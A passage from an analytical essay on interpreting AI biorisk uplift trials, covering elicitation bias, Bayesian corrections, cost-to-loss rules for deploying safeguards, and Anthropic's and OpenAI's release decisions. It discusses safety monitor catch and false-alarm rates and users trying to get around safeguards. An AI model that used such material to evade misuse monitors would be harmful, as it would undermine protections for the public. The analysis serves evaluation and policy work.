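Paskov and colleagues list ways to catch cheating, such as monitoring, restricted laptops and an amnesty after the study for participants who admit to it. Some practitioners then remove the cheaters from the data, which can introduce a new bias. Suppose the cheaters in the example were the keenest fifth of the control arm and would have succeeded 30% of the time unaided. Removing them leaves a control group that succeeds 17.5% of the time, which makes the ratio 2.3 instead of 2. It is safer to keep everyone in the analysis and use the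 confessions to calculate the formula's denominator.

These adjustments would change the laboratory trial's estimate only slightly. If a tenth of each arm had ignored its assignment, the estimated effect would move from the observed −1.4 percentage points to −1.7, and the 95% interval would widen from about (−9, +6) to about (−11, +8).

### How much do novices leave unused?

Weak elicitation is harder to measure, but *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* gives some idea of its size. Scale AI, which sells data and evaluations to AI developers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, ran this on-screen trial and published it in February 2026.

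The trial had two cohorts. Ten people, mostly with arts or social science backgrounds, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between using language models and using only the internet. Another 47 people with science backgrounds and programming experience did longer coding tasks, typically one each, either with language models or with only the internet. Alternating cancels out differences in general ability, but ten people are too few to show how much uplift varies between users, however many questions they answer. Some participants had worked on evaluating language models, so they were novices at biology but not necessarily at using AI.

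The main result, that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate, is almost certainly an odds ratio. The paper labels the interval of 2.63 to 6.87 as an odds ratio, and it reports adjusted accuracy of about 5% without models and just over 17% with them. Those rates give a risk ratio of about 3.4. With the same 5% base, the interval converts to risk ratios of roughly 2.4 to 5.3, so accuracy still more than doubled. The earlier calculation used this trial as a prior for laboratory work. Centring the widened prior on 3.4 instead of 4.16 lowers the probability of a doubling in the laboratory from 61% to 49%.

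The base rate of 5% is low partly because many questions asked people to pick every correct statement from a list, and one mistake made the whole answer wrong. The gain was about 12 percentage points, and people using the models still got about five answers in six wrong.

The researchers also gave most of the questions to language models with no human involved:

| Task set | Novices with models | Models alone |
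|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology questions | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench (practical biology research) | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Human pathogen questions | 41.3% | 41.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard general questions) | 27.8% | 10.7% on average, 21.1% for the best |

In the first two rows, novices who copied a model's answers could have scored 1.9 and 1.4 times as high. On the log scale, those are corrections of 0.67 and 0.36, well above the 0.20 for weak use in the invented table. These corrections may be too large, because users have to choose a model without knowing which one will do best. They also don't apply directly to laboratory work, where a chatbot can't do the task by itself.

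The last row, in which people added something, is less reliable. A few participants found questions from that exam posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

The participants' notes suggest why they fell short. In the treatment condition, 83% tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Novices who can't tell which answer is right may reject a correct one after checking it, even though checking is normally a good habit.

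In RAND's planning exercise, an extra team of practised model users did comparatively well, which also suggests that skill matters. Because there was only one such team, the result may indicate the direction of the bias but not its size.

Refusals seem to have been a smaller problem on screen. The paper reports that 89.6% of participants with models showed no sign of difficulty with safeguards. But the researchers used language models to classify participants' comments, and the classification looks noisy. It recorded model refusals for 25% of the treatment group and 22% of the control group, which had no access to models.

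### Strong on screen, weak at the bench

Accuracy on screen-based tasks more than tripled with language models, but in the laboratory slightly fewer people succeeded with them than without. If both trials estimated the same ratio, chance would produce a gap this wide only about 3% of the time.

The laboratory and on-screen results can both be right, because they estimate different ratios. Suppose a novice in a laboratory has to find the right method and then carry it out. Over eight weeks, 80% of people find it using the internet alone and 95% find it with a model, but in both groups only 7% of those who find it can carry it out. The overall success rates are then 5.6% without the model and 6.7% with it, a ratio of 1.2. If a test instead gave the same people 90 minutes to find the method, about what most of the on-screen questions allowed, the ratio might be 3 or 4.

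One result from Scale AI and SecureBio fits this explanation. For a long virology task, the researchers handed participants in both conditions the research paper that described the key method. The models' advantage disappeared, with average scores of 58% without them and 53% with them. The researchers suspect that supplying the paper turned a search problem into a reading problem. (They also left part of the instructions out by accident, so these scores are less reliable than the others.)

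An on-screen ratio is therefore most useful when the harm threshold concerns planning, or when the people being considered already have the manual skills. A skilled technician who lacks only the right protocol may get an uplift much closer to the on-screen figure than the novices in the laboratory trial did.

### Last year's models

Model age can enter the same equation as one more correction. Its mean grows with time if newer models help more, and its standard deviation grows because nobody knows how much more. If the rate of growth is constant but uncertain, then after *t* years

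mean correction = *g* × *t*

standard deviation = *s* × *t*

where *g* is the expected yearly growth in the log ratio and *s* is the uncertainty about that growth.

The forecasters' estimate for a 2026 repeat of the laboratory trial provides a rough value for *g*. They expected 7% of novices with models to succeed, up from 5.2%. If success without models stays the same, the log ratio grows by 0.3 in a year. (Some of that may reflect a belief that the first trial was unlucky.) With *s* also set at 0.3, and the earlier corrections included, the probabilities are:

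| Age of the trial's models | Ratio above 2 | Ratio above 5 | Ratio above 2 if expected growth is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 19% | 1.6% | 19% |
| 1 year | 34% | 5% | 21% |
| 2 years | 49% | 16% | 25% |
| 3 years | 59% | 29% | 29% |

For October 2026, about 15 months after mid-2025, the formula gives a 38% probability of a doubling. The last column shows that the probability rises even if expected growth is zero, because the estimate grows more uncertain over time. After two or three years, the probability depends more on the assumed growth than on the laboratory results.

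Newer evidence leaves the growth rate uncertain. In Anthropic's planning trials, the multiple rose by 0.50 on the log scale between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4, which came out about three months later. In its trials with experts, the multiple rose by only 0.08 in the roughly six months between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, then dipped slightly with Opus 4.6. If uplift in early planning is already near its ceiling, as Anterola and colleagues think, planning scores can stop rising even if models keep improving. None of these results comes from a laboratory, so they don't show how fast uplift in hands-on work is growing.

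The control arm also becomes outdated. Search engines now answer questions with AI, so Scale AI and SecureBio had to tell their control participants to avoid Google's AI summaries. As free tools improve, a new model's uplift over them may shrink while people's total ability continues to grow. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem, because the baseline shifts too gradually for anyone to notice how far capabilities have risen.

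Once a newer trial exists, the analyst has to decide how much weight the old one still deserves. A power prior raises the old trial's likelihood to a power between 0 and 1, which has the same effect as counting only that fraction of its participants. At a power of 0.5, the 4 successes among 77 people count as 2 among 38.5. Suppose that a repeat of the laboratory trial with newer models finds 12 successes among 77 people with them and 5 among 76 without. The probability of a doubling is then:

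| Weight on the old trial | Probability of a doubling |
|---|---|
| 100% | 27% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 25% | 52% |
| 0% | 63% |

A power prior widens the old estimate but doesn't move its centre. If newer models are stronger, the old treatment arm therefore still biases the result downward, though by less than it would at full weight. An analyst who expects newer models to be stronger should move the old estimate up before discounting it. Another option is to keep the old control arm and discard the old treatment arm, which in this example gives 66%. That works only if novices without AI are about as capable as they were in the first trial.

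### Are the corrections only guesses?

Every figure in the invented table of corrections is a judgement that the trial's own data can't confirm. Greenland accepts that this is typical of bias models. Some readers will prefer the unadjusted 8% because it at least comes from counting people who succeeded.

The unadjusted figure also contains a guess. Leaving the correction out is the same as setting its mean and standard deviation to zero, which means being certain that practised users and newer models would make no difference. Few people who have watched someone learn to use a chatbot would agree with that.

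More seriously, a developer could choose corrections that suit it, making a large one for fluent text and almost none for weak elicitation. Outsiders should therefore judge the corrections, as they should the priors. Turner and colleagues think four or five assessors from different disciplines are enough. Each of their assessors spent an hour judging one study, after at least an hour of preparation, and one person spent three hours or more on the checklist. This is much less time than eight weeks in a laboratory.

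Measurements of bias can replace some of the expert judgement. In *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta-analysis*, Rhodes, Turner and colleagues set out to combine expert assessment of each trial with evidence on the size of biases from a large collection of earlier trials. There are too few uplift trials to do this yet, but researchers can design new trials to measure some biases directly. For example, some practitioners already train participants to use AI before the study starts. If researchers trained a randomly chosen half of the treatment arm, the difference in performance between the two halves would show how much a lack of training lowers the measured uplift.

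The analyst can also report how large the correction would have to be to change the conclusion. In the running example, with a standard deviation of 0.3, a doubling becomes more likely than not only if the average correction reaches 0.93, meaning the trial understated the ratio by a factor of about 2.5. An average correction of only 0.01 is enough to raise the probability of a doubling to 10%. A developer who adds safeguards when that probability reaches 10% could therefore use this trial to clear a model only by claiming to know the size of its biases quite precisely, or by arguing that on balance they exaggerated the uplift.

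## How should the probability affect the decision to deploy?

Whether an exceedance probability of 8% justifies a precaution, such as stronger safeguards or a later release, depends on the precaution's drawbacks and how much harm it would prevent.

### The cost-to-loss ratio

Let *p* be the exceedance probability, *L* the loss that the precaution would avert if uplift really is above the threshold, and *C* the cost of the precaution, which somebody pays in either case. Without the precaution, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. The precaution is therefore worth taking when

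*p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* ÷ *L*

In the earlier invented example, unaided attacks cause 1,000 expected deaths a year and a regulator tolerates another 1,000, which puts the harm threshold at a doubling. Suppose for now that any model above the threshold triples the success rate, and so causes 1,000 deaths a year more than the regulator tolerates. If each death counts as a loss of $10 million, *L* is $10 billion a year. Safeguards that would prevent all of this cost $500 million a year in staff, computing and blocked research. The cost-to-loss ratio is 5%, and the laboratory trial gives these answers:

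| Assumptions | Probability of a doubling | Expected loss without safeguards | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical prior | 2% | $0.2 billion | No safeguards |
| Nearly flat prior | 8% | $0.8 billion | Safeguards |
| Nearly flat prior, corrected for bias | 19% | $1.9 billion | Safeguards |
| Forecasters' prior | 25% | $2.5 billion | Safeguards |

Every row uses the same nine successes, so the decision about the model depends on the assumptions, but only if safeguards cost between 2% and 25% of the loss. At 1%, all four analyses favour safeguards, and at 30%, none does. It makes sense to estimate this percentage first, because doing so may make an argument about priors unnecessary.

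Imperfect safeguards raise the line. If they stop only half the harm, the ratio is 10%, and the analysis with the nearly flat prior favours deploying without them. The line also depends on whose losses count. The developer pays much of *C*, but people outside the company would suffer nearly all of *L*. A company that counted only its own lawsuits and lost sales, at perhaps a tenth of *L*, would put the line at 50% and deploy without safeguards in every row of the table. This is a good reason for someone outside the company to set the ratio.

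### How far above the threshold?

The exceedance probability treats a ratio of 2.1 the same as a ratio of 10, although the second is far more dangerous. To take account of the difference, the analyst can replace the fixed loss with one that grows with uplift:

expected loss = *v* × *B* × ∫ (*r* − *T*) *f*(*r*) d*r*, for *r* from *T* upwards

Here *r* is a possible risk ratio, *f*(*r*) is its posterior density, *T* is the harm threshold, *B* is the baseline harm (1,000 deaths) and *v* is the value placed on each death. With simulated draws of *r*, the analyst subtracts 2 from each draw, counts negative results as zero, and takes the average.

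| Assumptions | Probability of a doubling | Average ratio if it is above 2 | Expected deaths beyond the tolerated number | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical prior | 2% | 2.3 | 8 | $0.1 billion |
| Nearly flat prior | 8% | 2.8 | 60 | $0.6 billion |
| Nearly flat prior, corrected for bias | 19% | 3.2 | 221 | $2.2 billion |
| Forecasters' prior | 25% | 2.6 | 145 | $1.4 billion |

In the last two rows, the forecasters' prior gives the higher probability of a doubling, but the bias correction gives the higher expected loss because it widens the posterior and makes very large ratios more likely. If safeguards cost $2 billion a year, the simple rule would require them only under the forecasters' prior, while the expected-loss rule would require them only under the bias correction.

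The expected-loss rule makes better use of the posterior, but it relies on the part of it that the data constrain least. About a third of the 221 deaths come from ratios above 5, which have a probability of only 1.6% in that analysis. If nobody in the control arm had succeeded, the flat prior on success rates would make the expected ratio infinite, and the rule would justify any precaution, however expensive. The solution is to use a prior that gives little weight to control rates near zero and to cap the ratio at the point where every attack succeeds.

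Neither rule counts harm below the threshold. Under the nearly flat prior, and assuming that attackers stop using a model that hinders them, the expected added harm is about 240 deaths a year, of which 180 fall below the threshold and are not counted. Anyone who thinks that no added deaths are tolerable should compare the full 240 with the cost of safeguards.

### Waiting for a significant result

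Doctors often adopt a new drug only if a trial shows it is significantly better than the old one. A developer could likewise add safeguards only after a significant finding of uplift. With a nearly flat prior, the p-value for the null hypothesis that uplift is at least the threshold equals the exceedance probability, so each test against the threshold corresponds to a cost-to-loss ratio. Under a minimum-effect test at the 2.5% level, the developer adds safeguards only when the exceedance probability reaches 97.5%, which is sensible only if the safeguards cost almost as much as the harm. Under a non-inferiority test at the same level, the developer adds them unless the probability is below 2.5%, which suits a ratio of 2.5%.

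A test of whether uplift differs from zero doesn't correspond to any ratio of losses from the two possible wrong decisions, because it ignores the threshold. Under such a test, the hypothetical trial with 480 successes against 400 would trigger safeguards even though its results almost rule out a doubling.

The economists Charles Manski and Aleksey Tetenov have criticised the same habit in medicine. In *Clinical Trial Design Enabling ε-Optimal Treatment Rules* (2015), they judge a decision rule by its regret, which is how much worse patients do on average under the rule than they would with the best treatment. Regret depends on both the chance of choosing the wrong treatment and how much worse that treatment is. They look for rules whose regret is small however well the treatments turn out to work, so they don't need a prior.

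A simple rule is to pick whichever treatment did better in the trial. To keep the maximum regret to 5 successes per 100 patients, this rule needs 6 patients per arm, while a rule that waits for a significant result at the 5% level needs 138. For a maximum regret of 1 per 100, the two rules need 145 and 3,488. Picking the apparent winner works with few patients because even a small trial usually reveals a big difference, and a wrong choice between similar treatments does little harm. Waiting for significance often leaves patients on the old treatment when the new one is better.

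Designing a trial for high power doesn't fix this. By the usual formula, a trial needs 309 patients per arm for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference. Manski and Tetenov calculate that the significance rule still has a maximum regret of 3.4 points in such a trial. The worst case is a true difference smaller than 10 points, which the trial is more likely to miss. In *Statistical Decision Properties of Imprecise Trials Assessing Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Drugs*, they reach a similar conclusion about some of the small trials run early in the pandemic.

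The same reasoning applies to a trial the size of the laboratory one. Suppose that 6% of people succeed without a model, that the loss grows with the ratio as in the last table, and that safeguards cost $500 million. A developer that adds safeguards only if the measured uplift differs significantly from zero has a maximum regret of about $2.5 billion a year. This maximum occurs when the true ratio is near 3, because the trial misses an uplift of that size about a quarter of the time. A developer that always adds safeguards and never runs a trial has a maximum regret of $500 million.

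Manski and Tetenov's rule shouldn't be copied into an uplift trial, because it treats the two possible mistakes as equally bad. Picking the apparent winner amounts to a cut-off of 50%, which suits safeguards whose burden is half the harm they prevent. Their guaranteed limit on regret also assumes that the trial's patients represent those whom doctors will treat. If the trial provides no information about some share of those patients, the limit can't fall below that share, however many people take part. Because no volunteer in an uplift trial is a real attacker, that share is 100% on a strict reading, and the trial provides no guarantee unless we assume a link between volunteers and attackers.

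### When another trial is worth its cost

More data have value only if they could change the decision. With the nearly flat prior and a ratio of 5%, the developer in the example adds safeguards and pays $500 million a year. A further trial is useful if it might bring the exceedance probability below 5%, so that the developer can drop them:

| Further evidence | Chance that the developer can drop the safeguards | Expected saving per year |
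|---|---|---|
| A repeat of the same size | 65% | $250 million |
| A trial with 500 people per arm | 82% | $380 million |
| Perfect knowledge of the ratio | 92% | $460 million |

These figures use the simple rule and assume that the trials have no bias. The saving is the avoided cost of safeguards minus the expected loss from dropping them when the true ratio is above 2. According to METR, the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, so even a repeat would be worth more than a hundred times its price.

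Someone who starts from the sceptical prior would release the model without safeguards. Perfect knowledge would also be worth about $230 million to them, because it might reveal a danger they would otherwise accept. Information is worth most when the probability is close to the cost-to-loss ratio, because a small change in the probability could then change the decision.

Further trials are pointless when no plausible result could change the decision. Suppose safeguards cost only 0.1% of the loss, and the trial has the bias described in the previous section, with an average correction of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Even a trial of unlimited size would have to show that the model *cut* success by about 40% to justify dropping the safeguards. The developer should add the safeguards and spend the money for further trials on measuring the bias instead.

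It also matters whether the developer adds safeguards before or after the trial. If it adds them at release and then runs a two-month trial, the safeguards cost about $80 million over those two months. If it releases the model without them during the trial, the expected loss over the same period is about $130 million under the nearly flat prior. Adding safeguards afterward may also be too late, because an attacker keeps whatever help the model has already given.

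A developer eager to drop its safeguards will want to check the data as they arrive. In a non-inferiority test at the 2.5% level, a model exactly at the threshold passes 2.5% of the time if the analyst tests once. If the analyst tests at five equally spaced points and stops at the first pass, the model passes about 7% of the time. Using a stricter level for each test, about 0.8% when there are five, brings the overall chance of passing back to 2.5%.

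Bayesian analysts don't adjust the posterior for the number of times they look at the data, because the same data give the same posterior no matter when the trial stops. If the prior is right and trials stop as soon as the exceedance probability falls below 5%, fewer than 5% of the models cleared this way will exceed the threshold on average. But if the prior is too sceptical of large uplift, each extra look is another chance to clear a dangerous model. Analysts can estimate how often that would happen by simulating the whole trial in advance, including the looks, with the true uplift set above the threshold.

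### What Anthropic and OpenAI decided

No developer has published a release decision that uses an exceedance probability and a cost-to-loss ratio in this way, as far as the documents covered here show. But both Anthropic and OpenAI have added safeguards while saying they didn't know whether the model needed them.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections against misuse and theft of the model. Its policy required ASL-3 if a model reached the threshold or if the company had not yet shown that the model was far enough below it. This puts the burden of proof on the company, as a non-inferiority test would. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* states that the company had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the protections, and that it might remove them if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic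 likewise said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company couldn't rule out that the model would help a novice terrorist.

The planning trial, in which Opus 4's multiple was 2.53 against an acceptable limit of 2.8, was one of several pieces of evidence. Anthropic also used expert red teaming, virology tasks and knowledge questions. In its report on the new protections, Anthropic cites Opus 4's "clearly superior performance" over Claude Sonnet 3.7 on these key evaluations.

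The trial alone would have supported the decision to use safeguards. With a nearly flat prior, the probability that the true multiple was above 2.8 is about 29% if Anthropic's published ± figures are standard deviations, and about 43% if they are standard errors. At those probabilities, safeguards were the better choice unless they cost more than roughly a third of the loss they would avert if the multiple was above 2.8.

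Few developers had even this much trial evidence. In a comparison of seven companies, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists Anthropic's trial and none for the other six. (It doesn't count OpenAI's GPT-4 trial.)

In July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code for its users. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) rates it "High" for biological and chemical risk, although the company had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI chose this rating because its earlier models were already close to the threshold, and a series of small improvements could take a model past it without any single one looking important.

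OpenAI based the rating on benchmarks and expert judgement. On one set of laboratory troubleshooting questions, every model tested beat the average human score of 40%. The biosecurity group SecureBio gave the agent ten questions that require searching the literature, chosen because OpenAI's earlier o3 model usually failed them. The agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. Seven outside experts spent three to five hours each with a version that didn't refuse requests. They thought it could help graduate students a great deal, but that beginners would still need practical skills. They also thought its mistakes could set people back by months.

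OpenAI ran a trial with novices, but it used the results to support the safeguards, not the rating. Contractors with technical backgrounds outside biology took two one-hour written quizzes, one with only search engines and similar tools, and one with the protected agent as well. The average score was 44.7% without the agent and 50.5% with it on one topic, and 37.8% without it and 36.9% with it on the other.

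OpenAI set a benchmark in advance, an effect of 0.6 standard deviations, and tested whether the real effect was larger. The p-values were 0.95 and 0.99, and OpenAI concluded that the agent had no large effect. That conclusion is right, and p-values this close to 1 support it, though a merely non-significant result wouldn't have. If the null hypothesis is instead an effect of at least 0.6, the p-values are about 0.05 and 0.01. With a flat prior, these are also the probabilities that the effect exceeds 0.6.

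OpenAI based the benchmark on the effect the trial had the power to detect rather than on a level of harm. On the first topic, 0.6 standard deviations is about 14 percentage points, and a smaller gain might still matter. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI treats the risk from piecing together harmless-looking answers as low because novices didn't gain "significant uplift". That argument is weaker because the 95% interval for the first topic runs from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 15.

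Developers soon began to take such precautions routinely. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card again gives a "High" rating without definitive evidence, this time to the model's reasoning version. Anthropic now has two biological and chemical thresholds, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. Its card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic judges that Opus 5 poses no more risk of this kind than Claude Mythos 5, and therefore gives it the same ASL-3 protections as Claude Opus 4.8.

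Comparing a new model with an older one is quick and needs no estimate of absolute uplift. But it can miss the gradual drift that worried OpenAI. If each model helps attackers 10% more than the last, and each comparison is too noisy to detect the difference, uplift more than doubles after eight releases. An occasional comparison with a fixed baseline would catch the cumulative increase.

### Trials take weeks, release decisions take days

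Trials played such a small part in these decisions because they take too long, according to METR's account of the laboratory trial, written by one of the people who ran it. A company typically has days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release, while a rigorous trial can take many weeks. Four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was running. Companies used to be able to rely on benchmarks instead, because a model that did worse than experts was probably safe. Models now outscore experts on most of the biology benchmarks, and a high score doesn't show whether a model is unsafe.

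METR suggests running a trial about every six months, with several models at once, instead of one for every release. The results would be used to check what benchmark scores mean. Companies could then keep using benchmarks between trials.

Even with this schedule, the evidence would always be slightly out of date. If each trial takes two months, the newest results describe models that are between two and eight months old. With the allowance for newer models from the previous section, the bias-corrected probability of a doubling would rise from 21% to 28% over that period. In a footnote, METR mentions a trial that keeps recruiting people as new models appear. This would shorten the gap, but the analysts would be looking at the data constantly and would need to plan for that.

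The proposal depends on a company being able to reverse a release. If a later trial finds a problem, it can tighten the safeguards on a model it runs on its own servers. METR thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. The proposal doesn't work for a model that people can download, or if a single misuse in those months would be catastrophic.

Finding people who can run trials is a bigger obstacle than money. This trial took a team of four more than a year. Its $1.9 million cost is not unusual, since the benchmarks that METR uses for comparison cost an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Most of the trial's cost is fixed, and adding another model is straightforward. METR expects trials of expert teams to be much harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and there is no agreed measure of success in novel research.

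METR also tells companies to build their safeguards before a trial shows that they need them. Filters for dangerous biology requests probably took months to develop, and a company that waits for a bad result will have to delay the model or release it with untested protections. A company should start building safeguards at a much lower probability than it would require to switch them on, because building them costs less than running them.

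Outsiders can't always use the trials that exist. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners, three were not expected to be published, for security or commercial reasons. If teams are more likely to withhold alarming results, estimates based on published trials will be too low.

### The dispute over precaution

Supporters of early safeguards say that developers who wait for proof that a model exceeds the threshold will act too late. Anthropic argues that adopting ASL-3 protections early let it develop and refine them before it needed them. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises OpenAI for its "High" rating and calls this kind of precaution essential for emerging technologies.

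Boaz Barak of OpenAI, quoted in *GPT Agent Is Standing By*, acknowledges that some people think the biological risk isn't real and that models only repeat what a search would find. An uplift trial can test this view because its control group can use a search engine. The evidence so far is mixed: novices with language models did much better on computer-based tasks, but not in the laboratory.

The laboratory result concerned models from mid-2025 with their safety filters off. Whether it shows that the safeguards of that period were unnecessary depends on what safeguards cost. It does if they cost 30% of the loss, but not if they cost 5%, because the probability of a doubling is still 8% to 25% in every analysis except the one with the sceptical prior. Critics and supporters may therefore disagree less about the trial than about the cost of safeguards.

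Much of that burden falls on legitimate researchers. Anthropic accepts that its filters may sometimes block legitimate questions. OpenAI tuned its monitors to catch as many dangerous exchanges as possible, and says they will sometimes block safe ones. On OpenAI's hardest test cases, the main monitor caught 84% of the exchanges it was meant to catch, but about a third of those it flagged were false alarms. Dangerous requests make up a far smaller share of real traffic than of a test set. If one biology request in 10,000 is dangerous, and the monitor catches 84% of those while wrongly blocking 1% of the rest, it will block about 120 legitimate requests for every dangerous one.

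A developer also risks acting on noise. If it runs many evaluations and adds safeguards whenever one looks worrying, it will have many false alarms. SecureBio's result of four correct answers out of ten could easily be partly luck, since a model that averages 1.5 correct answers, as o3 did, would do at least that well about 5% of the time. After the release of Opus 4, Ho and Berg asked in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* exactly how Anthropic had reached its conclusion and what can be learned from such evaluations about the real danger.

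"We could not rule it out" is also an incomplete reason for adding safeguards, because no trial brings the probability to zero. A company that adds safeguards at a probability of 1% implies that they cost no more than 1% of the loss from the harm, while one that waits until 20% implies a much larger share. If a company published its cut-off, outsiders could judge both the evidence and the value it places on avoiding the harm.

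Once a company has added safeguards on this basis, the uplift that matters for the released product is what remains with them in place, including for users who try to get around them. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* points out that OpenAI was saying for the first time that a system was safe because of its safeguards, and not just because it lacked dangerous abilities.

Cheaper safeguards would narrow the dispute. OpenAI planned to give vetted researchers in fields such as biodefence a less restricted version of the agent. It would answer detailed questions with both peaceful and harmful uses but still refuse to help with weapons. If a scheme like this halved the cost of safeguards in the running example, the cost-to-loss ratio would fall from 5% to 2.5%. Safeguards would then be justified under every prior in the example except the sceptical one, which gives a doubling a probability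 of 2.4%, just below the new ratio.
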